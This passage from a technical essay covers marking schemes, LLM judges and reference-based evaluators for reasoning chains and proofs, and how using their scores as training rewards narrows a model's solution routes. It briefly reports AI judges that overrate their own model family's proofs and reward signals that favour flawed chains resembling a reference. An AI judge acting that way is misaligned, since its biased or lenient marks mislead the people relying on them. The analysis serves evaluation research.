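| Matched solution, plain scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Matched solution, approachability scheme | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Matched solution, milestone scheme | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Matched solution, hybrid scheme | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| Average mark for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |

Most of the improvement came from the approachability scheme. On MathArena, the matched solution reduced the error by only 0.05 points, and the scheme reduced it by another 0.94. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because averaging several marks from the single-call grader didn't consistently improve the results. The schemes mainly helped with partial credit. The single-call grader already recognised complete proofs, but it gave almost every proof at least 3 points.

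The experiment doesn't show whether matching helps. Mahdavi and colleagues never gave the grader a solution from the wrong group, or the same solution for every proof, so a scheme based on any correct solution might have worked just as well. Ma and colleagues had found a similar pattern on ProofBench with official solutions and no matching.

The matching rule can also pick the wrong group. Suppose reference X proves statements P, Q and R in that order, and reference Y proves Q, S and T. A proof that establishes Q, then P, then R contains every step of X, but RefGrader would match it to Y because both begin with Q.

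Incorrect references are another risk. Mahdavi and colleagues describe their references as correct, but the clustering prompt keeps solution attempts that may be wrong and chooses among them based on brevity, originality and typesetting. The grading prompt then treats the chosen solution as guaranteed correct, so a valid proof could lose points for contradicting a mistaken forum post.

RefGrader can store the results of clustering, analysis and scheme design, so each new proof needs two calls. But it relies on a supply of human solutions, which most problems outside popular competitions don't have.

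A proof that takes a route nobody posted is still graded with the scheme from the nearest group. The grading prompt allows alternative steps that serve the same purpose, but only if the proof develops them in full. A proof that completes half of a 2-point step on the reference's route can earn 1 point, but a half-finished step on another route earns nothing, even if its central idea is correct.

### Joining routes into a graph

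A set of separate references can also fail to match a chain that starts on one route and finishes on another. MVPBench, the benchmark of physical scenes by Dong and colleagues, deals with this by combining the routes for each question into a directed graph. Each key step is a node, and an arrow leads from each step to the one that follows it. The evaluator maps the model's steps onto the graph and calculates three measures:

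- Path Validity Rate: the share of links in the model's chain that the graph contains.
- Path Coverage Score: the length of the longest stretch of the chain that follows the graph, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- CoT Match Score: the harmonic mean of the other two.

For the coat problem, chain A adds the route 20 → 60 → 6 → 54 to the graph, and chain B adds 67.5% → 54. Chain E is valid: "25% of 80 is 20. 80 minus 20 is 60. 90% of 60 is 54." But the graph has no arrow from 60 to 54, so only one of E's two links matches, and its validity rate is 0.5. If coverage is measured against the three links of A's route, it is 1/3, and the match score is 0.4. Chain D could score 1 on all three measures if the evaluator mistook "10% of 60 is 8" for the step in A that it resembles.

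Adding the missing arrow would raise E's validity rate to 1. This is less work than writing another reference chain, but an annotator has to think of the link first.

MVPBench partly compensates for missing links with a separate step accuracy score, for which GPT-4o can accept a valid step that no reference contains. The two scores can rank models differently. When the models were given a single image per question, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a slightly higher match score than OpenAI's o3 (74 against 72), but GPT-4o accepted only 57% of its steps, compared with 75% of o3's.

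Dong and colleagues also adjust the measures for the number of routes. If the model gives Nₘ routes and the annotators recorded Nᵣ, then

adjusted validity = validity × min(Nₘ, Nᵣ) / Nᵣ

adjusted coverage = coverage × exp[−α(Nₘ / Nᵣ − 1)]

where α sets the penalty for giving too many routes. A model that gives one perfect chain when annotators recorded two has an adjusted validity of 0.5. That is reasonable for measuring how many routes a model can find, but not for grading one argument. The coverage formula has the opposite problem. With α = 1, it raises the same chain's score from 1 to 1.65, which is above the intended maximum.

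Graphs take a lot of human work. MVPBench has 1,211 questions, and 31 annotators spent almost seven weeks preparing the data. They recorded 2.67 routes per question on average and 16 at most, but most questions have only one or two.

Four physics-trained undergraduates scored between 96 and 99 on the route measures for 100 of the questions, after seeing the annotated key steps and being told to cover them all. Their scores show that people can reproduce the annotated routes, but not whether the graphs contain the routes people would choose for themselves.

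### Awarding points for results

A milestone is a statement that a proof must establish, by any method. In its milestone variant, RefGrader prompts the model to write the scheme in terms of milestones. For example, the scheme should award points for establishing a lower bound on some quantity, not for applying a particular inequality to get one.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Two of these schemes show the difference. One problem defines a sequence in which each term is the number of divisors of the previous term plus a constant, and asks for a proof that the sequence eventually repeats. The scheme gives 4 of its 7 points for showing that the sequence is bounded. The bound can cover every term or only the later ones, and it can be proved by induction, contradiction or descent.

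The other problem is to count the pairs of paths on a grid that never meet. The scheme follows a solution that counts all 4,900 pairs, uses the reflection principle to count the 3,150 that meet, and subtracts to get 1,750. Six of the seven points are for stages of this calculation. A solver could instead count the non-meeting pairs directly, one diagonal of the grid at a time, without needing either total. A judge that applied the scheme literally would give this solution only one point, for the final answer.

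Milestones did about as well as approachability weighting in RefGrader's tests. On MathArena, milestones had a slightly lower error (1.26 against 1.33), and on the IMO Shortlist the two were almost equal. RefGrader does not report separate results for proofs that took unusual routes, so it is unclear whether milestones helped with the proofs that need them most.

They also tried weighting milestones by approachability. This hybrid did no better than the plain scheme on MathArena and was the worst of the five-step versions on the IMO Shortlist. They attribute this to a conflict between the two ideas, because approachability describes a step in one particular solution, while a milestone can be independent of any solution.

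The earlier problem about towers of eight cubes illustrates the conflict. On one route, the hard part is noticing that every tower corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so a hybrid scheme might turn this into the milestone "shows that the count includes every tower once" and give it most of the points. But a solver who splits the problem by the colour of the unused cube reaches that milestone almost at once and has most of their work left in the three calculations that follow. This explanation is plausible, but Mahdavi and colleagues did not test it separately.

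Milestones add little work if a scheme is needed anyway, because they require no extra solutions or calls. The difficulty is choosing statements that every valid route has to prove. "The reduced price is 60" describes a result, but chain B never establishes it. RefGrader's prompt specifies that milestones must be logically necessary whatever the route, but the model writes them from one solution, so they may include results that other routes can avoid. Sometimes the final answer is the only result that all routes share, which leaves a scheme that treats every route equally with little basis for partial credit.

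### Adding a clause for other methods

A scheme can keep its route-specific points if the judge has instructions for handling other routes. Qu and colleagues tested several sets of instructions while choosing a grader for QED-Nano, a small model they trained to write proofs. They used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 438 human-graded solutions from MathArena as the test set.

Two of the prompts came from the work on ProofBench. Both instruct the judge to map a different but valid method to equivalent points in the scheme. The ordinary version also forbids deducting points for scheme steps that the other method doesn't need, while the strict version instructs the judge to "auto-penalize" omitted steps. Qu and colleagues adopted the strict version, which had an error of 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the ordinary one.

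The strict instructions can conflict. Under the coat problem's original scheme, with one point for 60 and one for 54, chain B should get both points by mapping but lose one for leaving out the 60. The prompt doesn't specify which instruction takes priority.

The least flexible prompt, which instructed the judge to follow the scheme exactly and had no clause for other methods, also did poorly. Its error of 1.57 was the highest of the five prompts tested. The prompts differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that including such a clause helped.

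Qu and colleagues calculated these errors after subtracting the average mark for each problem, because their training method depends only on differences between solutions to the same problem. If human graders give three proofs 7, 3 and 2 points and the judge gives them 5, 1 and 0, the error is zero. The strict prompt's advantage therefore can't come from lowering every mark by the same amount, although that may be why strictness helped the more generous judges on ProofBench. But the average error can still hide mistakes on unusual proofs, because a prompt that wrongly penalises a few valid alternatives can still have a lower average error if it is more accurate on a larger number of ordinary proofs.

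Qu and colleagues also tested whether the judge should see a full reference proof as well as the scheme. This slightly increased the error for all three judges:

| Judge | Scheme only | Scheme and reference proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort | 1.16 | 1.24 |

The final grader does not use the reference proof. The differences behind this choice are small, and they were measured against Gemini 3 Pro's marks for solutions to 60 problems, not human marks. But the ProofBench results under strict instructions supported the same choice, so there is little reason to lengthen the prompt with a reference proof once the judge has a detailed scheme.

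Similar clauses are now common. The grader in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) accepts alternative methods, reordered steps and valid shortcuts, and reviews each response eight times. The prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a warning that the reference may not be the only valid solution. *QEDBENCH* (2026) required its 48 human expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference.

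A clause is easy to add, but it depends on the judge recognising an equivalent step. Naming the known alternatives in the scheme leaves less to the judge. One of Qu and colleagues' schemes, for a geometry problem, has two marking lists, one for a proof that uses a theorem about paired points in a triangle and one for a direct calculation of angles. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead includes alternatives as "bonus" items beside the recommended steps. Neither approach helps with a route the scheme's writer didn't foresee.

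The system in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) marked calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, once with a fixed list of required steps and once with a flexible scheme that credited uncommon methods. It then gave the student the higher mark. On the four quizzes used to compare the approaches, these final marks agreed more closely with teaching assistants' marks than the marks from either scheme alone.

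The method doubles the number of grading calls and can increase false acceptances. Yu and colleagues found that the flexible scheme sometimes gave the lower mark, when individual steps looked right but didn't fit together or contained a numerical error. Keeping the higher mark then discards the more accurate judgement.

### When a model writes the scheme

Language models wrote most of these schemes, and they can add requirements that a correct answer doesn't need to meet. *RubricBench* (2026) compared 732 criteria written by models with 574 written by people. Of the models' criteria, 13.7% were rigid but largely unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the people's.

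A poor marking scheme can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such schemes, cites an experiment on JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge answers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a scheme to 42.9% with schemes that a model had generated naively.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes an attempt to write criteria automatically by comparing a flawed answer with an expert's and turning the differences into requirements. The resulting criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which risked penalising valid answers that made other choices. A single reference can therefore narrow a scoring scheme even if the judge never sees the reference.

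A practical way to check each criterion is to look for a valid chain that would fail it. The coat problem's original scheme does not pass this check, because chain B is valid but fails at least one criterion.

### A scheme for the coat problem

The scheme below has four criteria, each worth one point, and a chain passes only if it earns all four.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
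| Takes account of both discounts, separately or combined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Applies the coupon to the reduced price, or does something equivalent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no false calculation that the answer depends on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches 54, having earned the other three points | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Chain B gets the second point because it applies the coupon to the reduced price by taking 90% of the remaining 75%. Chain C loses that point because it takes 10% of 80, which makes its answer wrong. Chain D sets up the problem correctly but calculates 10% of 60 as 8, and under the last criterion it earns no point for an answer that rests on this mistake. Read literally, the original scheme would have scored D higher than B.

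In the third criterion, the words "that the answer depends on" protect a chain that makes a mistake, notices it and starts again.

Chain E, which takes 90% of 60, also gets full marks. A harder case is a chain that applies the coupon first: "10% of 80 is 8, which leaves 72. 25% of 72 is 18, which leaves 54." The price is the same because the order of the two reductions doesn't matter, but the chain never applies the coupon to the reduced price. It passes only if the judge recognises the calculation as equivalent. To accept it every time, an examiner could reword the second criterion to require that whichever discount comes second apply to the price left by the other.

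## Testing an evaluator before relying on it

A marking scheme that accepts chain B on paper may still reject it in practice, because a judge has to apply the scheme. To find out, one has to run the evaluator on chains whose quality is already known. The procedure is the same for a similarity score, a step checker or a judge:

1. Collect chains from the kinds of problem and the models that the evaluator will face.
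2. Have at least two experts label each chain independently, and settle their disagreements.
3. Run the evaluator on the same chains.
4. Compare its scores with the labels, separately for sound and flawed chains.
5. If the evaluator has to give verdicts, use some of the chains to choose a cut-off.
6. Check the cut-off on chains that played no part in choosing it.

Most published evaluators come with some version of this test, but the results depend heavily on which chains and labels the testers choose.

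### Inserted errors and natural errors

To test ROSCOE, Golovneva and colleagues took reference chains from six datasets and used a program to damage half of them, applying one of 12 rules to each. The rules included repeating, deleting or negating a step, shuffling the steps, and changing a number. A good score should separate the damaged chains from the intact ones.

They also collected 965 chains that language models had written for problems from five other datasets. Five experts rated each chain's overall quality from 1 to 5 and marked the errors in its steps, which took about two and a half minutes per chain. Anonymous crowd workers had proved too inaccurate, even when paid more than $30 an hour.

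On the damaged chains, the best Somers' D for each dataset was between 0.79 and 1.00, and at least 0.88 on five of the six. On the model-written chains, it was between 0.54 and 0.82. Each figure is the highest across all of ROSCOE's reference-free scores, three embedding models and every error type. The table shows which error each of the lower figures refers to, and how well the best score did on overall quality.

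| Dataset | Chains | Best D for any error | Error | Chains with that error | Best D for overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 210 | 0.82 | redundancy | 25 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 0.64 | redundancy | 13 | 0.32 |
| e-SNLI | 151 | 0.80 | invented content | 4 | 0.30 |
| CosmosQA | 195 | 0.66 | redundancy | 15 | 0.18 |
| SemEval | 209 | 0.54 | redundancy | 19 | 0.20 |

The 0.80 on e-SNLI is based on four chains. On DROP, the score that reached 0.82 for redundancy reached only 0.04 for overall quality. The last column is the relevant one for identifying good chains, but even its highest value means that the score orders only about two thirds of pairs correctly.

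Reporting the best of many results can also make a metric look better than it is, purely by chance. With one embedding model, DROP has 11 reference-free scores and 11 kinds of label, which makes 121 correlations. If none of the scores measured anything, about six correlations would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, and a summary of the best results would include the largest. Golovneva and colleagues left out correlations that failed this test, which removed some flukes but not all. A safer method is to choose the score on one set of chains and report its result on another.

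Inserted errors are easier to find than the errors models make, partly because the mix of error types is different. ROSCOE detected copied steps almost perfectly but did not consistently detect deleted ones. Yet the experts found repetition in only 10 of the 965 model-written chains and a missing step in 396.

ROSCOE's embedding model had also trained on chains damaged by the same rules. Its Info-Chain score measures how similar the whole chain is to the source. For shuffled steps in EntailmentBank, the score's Somers' D rose from −0.02 before this training to 0.94 afterwards. But on the model-written chains, the trained version's values for overall quality ranged from −0.04 to 0.11. The model had apparently learned to recognise the program's damage rather than bad reasoning in general.

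Testing an evaluator on inserted errors is still an easy way to rule it out, since an evaluator that misses a negated step is unlikely to find a subtle gap in an argument.

### When a perfect result means little

ROSCOE's main tables compare each chain with the source, even for older metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore, which researchers normally use with a reference. Without a reference, ROUGE-L's best values on the damaged chains were only 0.11 to 0.37. With reference chains, ROUGE and BERTScore reached 1.00 on all six datasets, and BLEURT reached 0.77 to 1.00, according to an appendix.

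The perfect results follow from how Golovneva and colleagues built the test. The intact chains are the reference chains, so each matches its reference exactly, and any change the metric can detect lowers the score. A program that only checked whether two texts were identical would also get 1.00. The test includes no valid chains that differ from their references, so it cannot show whether the metric would wrongly reject such chains.

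These figures are also best cases. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, ROUGE-1 scored 0.00 when the program shuffled the steps or the numbers, because the chain still contained the same words.

The model-written chains are more informative. On GSM8K, adding a reference raised ROUGE-L's Somers' D for overall quality from 0.18 to 0.59. ROSCOE's scores reached 0.32 without a reference and 0.81 with one. On e-SNLI, adding a reference raised ROUGE-L's result only from 0.22 to 0.23. This difference may arise because school word problems often have one natural sequence of calculations, while people can explain in many ways why one sentence follows from another. A fair comparison of two evaluators should therefore give both the same material and cover more than one kind of problem.

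### Cut-offs that do not transfer

Among ROSCOE's datasets, a repetition cut-off of about 0.95 on the Info-Chain score worked for EntailmentBank but not for EQASC, a set of explanations for science questions. Golovneva and colleagues found similar shifts between datasets for both ROSCOE's scores and the older metrics.

A score can rank chains perfectly on two datasets and still have no cut-off that works on both. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that intact chains score 0.96 to 0.99 and damaged ones 0.90 to 0.94 on one dataset, while on another the ranges are 0.88 to 0.92 and 0.80 to 0.86. Somers' D is 1 on both datasets because every intact chain scores higher than every damaged chain from the same dataset. But a cut-off of 0.95 separates intact from damaged chains perfectly on the first dataset and flags every chain on the second.

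The cut-off needs to be checked on labelled chains from each kind of problem, and again whenever the model that writes the chains changes. A new model may write longer or terser chains, which can shift the scores even if the reasoning is equally good.

### Labels that favour the reference

Human labels can share the evaluator's bias. Suppose a test set has 60 sound chains that follow the reference solution, 20 sound chains that take other routes, and 20 flawed chains. A perfect evaluator judges all 100 correctly, while one that accepts only the first 60 judges 80 correctly. But if the raters have the reference solution in front of them and wrongly reject 15 of the 20 alternatives, the perfect evaluator's measured accuracy falls to 85% and the biased one's rises to 95%.

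*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides indirect evidence that what raters see affects their labels. Some annotators checked texts for a fixed list of errors and also rated overall quality, while others rated quality without seeing the list. The first group's quality ratings correlated more strongly with those errors. A reference solution might focus raters' attention in the same way, although the study did not test this.

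ROSCOE's raters saw only the problem and the chain. This avoids bias from seeing a reference solution, but on hard problems a rater without one may miss errors. One compromise is to have raters give a verdict first, then show them the reference and let them revise the verdict if they can point to a specific error.

*QEDBENCH* relies instead on its instructions, which are to grade a proof on its soundness, whatever approach it takes. It covers 272 university-level problems in ten areas of mathematics and computer science, with proofs by five AI models. Experts graded proofs in the fields they publish in. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements.

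The experts also had a marking scheme for each problem, which could still influence them. For a problem about orderings of numbers that alternately rise and fall, the experts' scheme details one proof that pairs up orderings so that they cancel and another that uses generating functions. A separate scheme that only the AI judges used also accepts a proof by recurrence. An expert who followed the first scheme closely might have marked down a recurrence proof despite the instructions. *QEDBENCH* acknowledges that it may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

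### Lenient judges and family bias

Seven AI judges graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%. But it accepted 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed. For every 1,000 proofs, that is about 128 false acceptances and 83 false rejections. About a fifth of its verdicts are therefore wrong, but the two kinds of error largely cancel out in the pass rate.

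GPT-5.2 Pro accepted a similar share of the failed proofs, 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. Most of these judges now have successors, so the rates matter less than the fact that a pass rate can look reasonable even when the judge accepts many failed proofs.

Averages over all subjects can also hide errors in individual subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's marks in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, marks from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were 0.14 and 0.15 too low, possibly because they marked down solutions for omitting steps that experts take for granted.

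Some of the "proofs" contained only the problem statement and an error message, because the model had failed to produce an answer. The experts gave these zero, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5. Adding a few blank or irrelevant chains to any test set is easy and can reveal this kind of scoring error.

*QEDBENCH* found almost no sign that judges favoured models from their own family. It estimated how much higher a judge marked proofs from its own family, after accounting for the experts' marks and the judge's general strictness. The effect ranged from −0.014 for DeepSeek to +0.033 for Gemini, which is small compared with the leniency in combinatorics. On ProofBench, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by about 0.2 on the same scale. Family bias may therefore depend on the model and the task, so a result for one judge may not hold for another.

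*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a check for this bias that needs no human marks. For each response, it compares a judge's rating with the average rating from judges of other model families. A judge that is generous to everyone would also rate its own family's responses above that average, so the tester should check whether the gap is larger for those responses than for other families' responses.

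### A test with four groups of chains

None of these tests separates validity from closeness to the reference, but a test with four groups of chains can do so. The table shows invented results for an evaluator that uses chain A as its reference for the coat problem and similar references for other problems.

| Group | Example | Chains | Accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, on the reference route | chain A in other words | 50 | 49 | 49 |
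| Valid, on another route | chain B | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Flawed, close to the reference | chain D | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| Flawed, distant from the reference | "Paying 75% and then 90% means paying 65%. 65% of 80 is 52." | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The evaluator gives 170 correct verdicts out of 200, an accuracy of 85%. It catches 96% of the flawed chains and accepts 74% of the valid ones. These figures don't show that it rejects half of the valid chains that take other routes.

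In an ordinary sample, the problem would be even harder to see. Suppose 60% of the chains are valid and follow the reference route, 5% are valid and take another, 30% are flawed but close to the reference, and 5% are flawed and distant. The same evaluator would have an accuracy of 94%. The test therefore needs a fixed number of chains in each group instead of whatever mixture a model produces.

The gap between the two valid groups (98% and 50% accepted) measures how much the evaluator penalises routes that differ from the reference. The gap between the two flawed groups (8% and 0% accepted) measures how much it rewards resemblance to the reference. With 50 chains per group, the margin of error on the 50% figure is about 14 percentage points. This sample is large enough to establish the 48-point gap between the valid groups, but too small to distinguish a 10% rejection rate from a 20% one.

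If a judge accepts few chains that take a different route from the reference, the reference may be the cause, or unusual arguments may simply be harder to judge. To check, the tester can run the same judge on the same chains without the reference. The tester can also keep the chains fixed and replace the reference with a solution that takes another route. If the judge then accepts a chain it had rejected and rejects one it had accepted, its verdicts depend on the reference and not on the reasoning.

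*Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) tested a multilingual benchmark by keeping the outputs fixed and building different references from the same human annotations. For Hindi, changing the reference reversed which of two outputs scored higher. Those outputs came from human annotators, so the size of the effect may differ for chains written by models.

The groups are useful only if their chains are labeled correctly. Ideally, experts decide whether each chain is valid before they see the reference solution, and someone else then compares the chain's route with the reference. Each problem should supply chains for all four groups, since otherwise a difference between groups might only reflect differences in problem difficulty. The flawed chains should contain errors that models made naturally, for the reasons ROSCOE's results showed.

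No published test set for reasoning chains appears to have this full design. The closest is probably *PRMBench* (2025), which includes a section that tests step checkers on several correct solutions to the same question. But that section contains only correct solutions and does not sort them by their distance from a reference. Researchers still use PRMBench, for example in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

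*MAC-Bench* (2026) uses part of the design for AI agents that carry out business and software tasks. It tests whether its grader passes the reference solution's result and "legal alternative" results, which make a different permitted choice, and whether it fails the untouched starting state. In all 48 tasks, the grader passed the reference result and failed the starting state. These checks concern the final state of a system, so they do not show whether a grader can follow an unfamiliar argument.

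The competition problems that Yang and colleagues collected would be a good starting point for a full test because they already come with several human strategies and separate labels for strategy and validity. The main remaining task would be to find enough flawed chains for each strategy.

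## When the score selects or trains the model

An evaluator that gives chain B a low score for differing from chain A reduces diversity only in the scores. The model can still write B, and a better evaluator could correct the result by rescoring the same chains. But if developers use those scores to filter or train the model, it may stop writing B, leaving no B chains to rescore. Recent experiments found that models lose valid routes even when every valid route earns full credit.

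### Selection, filtering and reward

The mildest use of a score is to select among outputs: the model writes several chains for a problem, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the model writes two kinds of chain, A and B, equally often, and the evaluator always prefers A. With eight chains, the program picks B only if all eight are B, which happens about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). Users would rarely see B, although the model would still write it half the time.

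A new problem usually has no reference chain, so selection tends to rely on a step checker or a judge that works without one. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a solution with a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5. No number meets both conditions, but the step checker scored the step 0.973, and the system's final answer was wrong.

Developers also use scores to filter training data. They collect many chains, discard those that score below a cut-off and train a model on the rest. With chain A as the reference and a ROUGE-1 cut-off of 0.5, the filter would discard the valid chain B and keep the flawed chains C and D.

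In reinforcement learning, the score is used as the reward. The model generates several chains for a problem, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round starts from the updated model, so the effect of a small preference in the scoring can build up over hundreds of rounds.

### A reward calculation for the coat problem

Developers often add a penalty that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The training objective is then

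maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ gives the starting model's probability for each chain, and π gives the new model's. The KL divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal for every chain, and it grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty for this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best possible π. Setting the derivative for each chain y to zero, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

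R(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every chain, this rearranges to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model writes chains A and B equally often, the reward is ROUGE-1 similarity to chain A, and β is 0.25.

| Chain | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / 0.25) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.00 | 54.6 | 95.4% |
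| B | 50% | 0.24 | 2.6 | 4.6% |

With β at 1, A's share would be only 68%. If both chains earned the same reward, the exponential factors would cancel and each would stay at 50%.

The score also favors flawed chains that resemble the reference. If the model starts with A, B and D equally likely, and D has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90, the new probabilities are 58% for A, 39% for D and 3% for B. The invalid chain D becomes 14 times as likely as the valid chain B.

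This kind of training can also make the evaluator look better without improving it, because the model mostly stops writing the valid chains that the evaluator wrongly rejects. If the evaluator rejects B, it wrongly rejects half of the original model's valid chains (A and B), but only about 5% of the trained model's.

According to the formula, a judge that gives other methods full credit, as QED-Nano's grading rules are meant to ensure, should leave the balance between valid methods unchanged. Testing this requires a measure of variety that does not depend on accuracy.

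### Measuring variety separately from accuracy

A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It rises when a model finds new routes, but also when the model becomes more reliable on a single route. Counting the different correct solutions among k attempts has a similar weakness, because a more accurate model has more correct attempts to count.

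d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, instead measure the chance that two correct solutions to the same problem differ. If q is the share of correct solutions that take a given route, then

pairwise diversity = 1 − (sum of q² over all routes)

The result is 0 if every correct solution takes the same route and 0.5 if two routes are equally common. In the coat calculation, training on similarity to A lowers the result from 0.5 to 0.09. In the earlier example of a model with four routes, the result is 0.635. This equals the expected false rejection rate for a randomly chosen reference, because both are the chance that two valid chains take different routes.

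### Rewarding only correct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, with five kinds of task: colouring graphs, solving number puzzles, writing Python, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks each solution and identifies its type. In the number puzzles and algebra problems, the types are different routes to the same answer. In the graph and ingredient tasks, they are different valid answers.

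When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three reinforcement learning methods, using rewards that depended only on correctness, pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

Frontier models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of 128 graph problems eight times. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but the eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The experiment did not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what caused the repetition.

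Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share of the solutions a model found in 320 attempts. They followed two training runs, which used the methods PPO and GRPO.

| Run | Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Valid solutions found |
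|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO | step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

The untrained PPO model found only 9.7% of the solutions, mainly because it rarely used the required format. Training first increased the share of solutions it found, then reduced it. The share also roughly halved on problems that the model could solve throughout, so forgetting hard problems doesn't fully explain the loss.

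The model could still complete some of the missing solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied only a first number and operation, such as "4 ×", the rate at which it completed a solution with that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2% after PPO training, and from 10.4% to 18.8% after GRPO training. Much of the narrowing therefore happens at the first step.

In a third experiment, reported in *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and identified each query's strategy from its structure. Standard GRPO and three variants raised accuracy on one attempt from 25% to between 52% and 56%, but the trained models produced only 34% to 39% of the original model's correct strategies. Even an unchanged model would not reproduce all of them, since a rare strategy can appear in one set of 128 attempts and not in the next.

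All three experiments rewarded correct results rather than similarity to a single reference chain. Training can therefore narrow a model's routes even without a reference chain. Because none of the experiments tested the effect of rewarding similarity, the 95% in the coat example is still a calculation rather than a measurement.

### Why equal rewards do not keep routes equal

The formula describes the best possible outcome for a given β, which training may not reach. Some developers also leave out the penalty, as Tan and colleagues did in their work on PAPO. Without it, every mixture of valid chains gets the same average reward, so the objective doesn't favor a varied model over a repetitive one.

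Sampling then favours common routes, because the update strengthens only the correct chains that appear in the batch. A route with a 5% share is absent from 44% of batches of 16 chains, and one with a 1% share is absent from 85%. Common routes are therefore strengthened more often, which makes them more common still in the next batch. Early luck can also favour an unusual route. Moussa and colleagues found that some trained models settled on a strategy that the original model had rarely used.

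A penalty helps, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it only opposes the pressure towards a single outcome, which comes from the goal of maximising average reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of valid outputs. In that case, training with a small β may move towards a few valid outputs because that is an easier way to avoid invalid ones. When d'Aliberti and colleagues increased β, their model kept more variety but solved fewer problems.

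The direction of the KL penalty may also matter. The usual version mainly discourages chains that the starting model would rarely write. Reversing the two models in the KL term mainly discourages dropping chains that the starting model did write. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the usual version led to one solution style and the reversed version to several. But in the SQL experiment, a method with the reversed penalty was among those that kept at most 39% of strategies.

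Replaying old solutions worked better there. Before training, Moussa and colleagues used the original model to collect correct queries with different approaches, then mixed these into the training. The resulting model kept 62% of the original strategies. It solved 74.8% of questions within 128 attempts, about the same as the 73.7% for the best of the other methods, but found 9.1 correct strategies per question compared with 6.2.

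d'Aliberti and colleagues used a similar method that stores one example of each type of solution found during training and practises all of them equally often. This preserved more variety than practising each type in proportion to how often the model had found it. Both methods need a way to recognise different routes, which is much harder in ordinary prose than in SQL or number puzzles.

### Training on several solutions per problem

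For ordinary solutions, one option is Reasoning Path Divergence, the step-matching measure that Ju and colleagues developed. If the shorter solution's summary has steps a₁ to aₘ, the longer one's has steps b₁ to bₙ, and cos is the similarity between the embeddings of two steps, then

distance = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

For example, suppose two steps of a three-step summary have close matches at distances of 0.05 and 0.10, while the third's best match is at 0.60. The distance between the solutions is 0.25.

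Ju and colleagues also checked the judge they had used to test this measure. They gave it 100 pairs of solutions, of which people had labelled 50 as taking different routes and 50 as taking the same one. It judged 78 pairs correctly (41 different and 37 similar), so it mistook 26% of the similar pairs for different ones. This is close to the 27% success rate of random selection when they tested the measure, so random selection may have found hardly any pairs that really differed.

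They then selected 100 problems with three very different solutions each and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these 300 examples. They trained a comparison model on 300 random problems with one solution each. The table shows the share of problems each model solved within 16 attempts.

| Benchmark | One solution per problem | Three different solutions |
|---|---|---|
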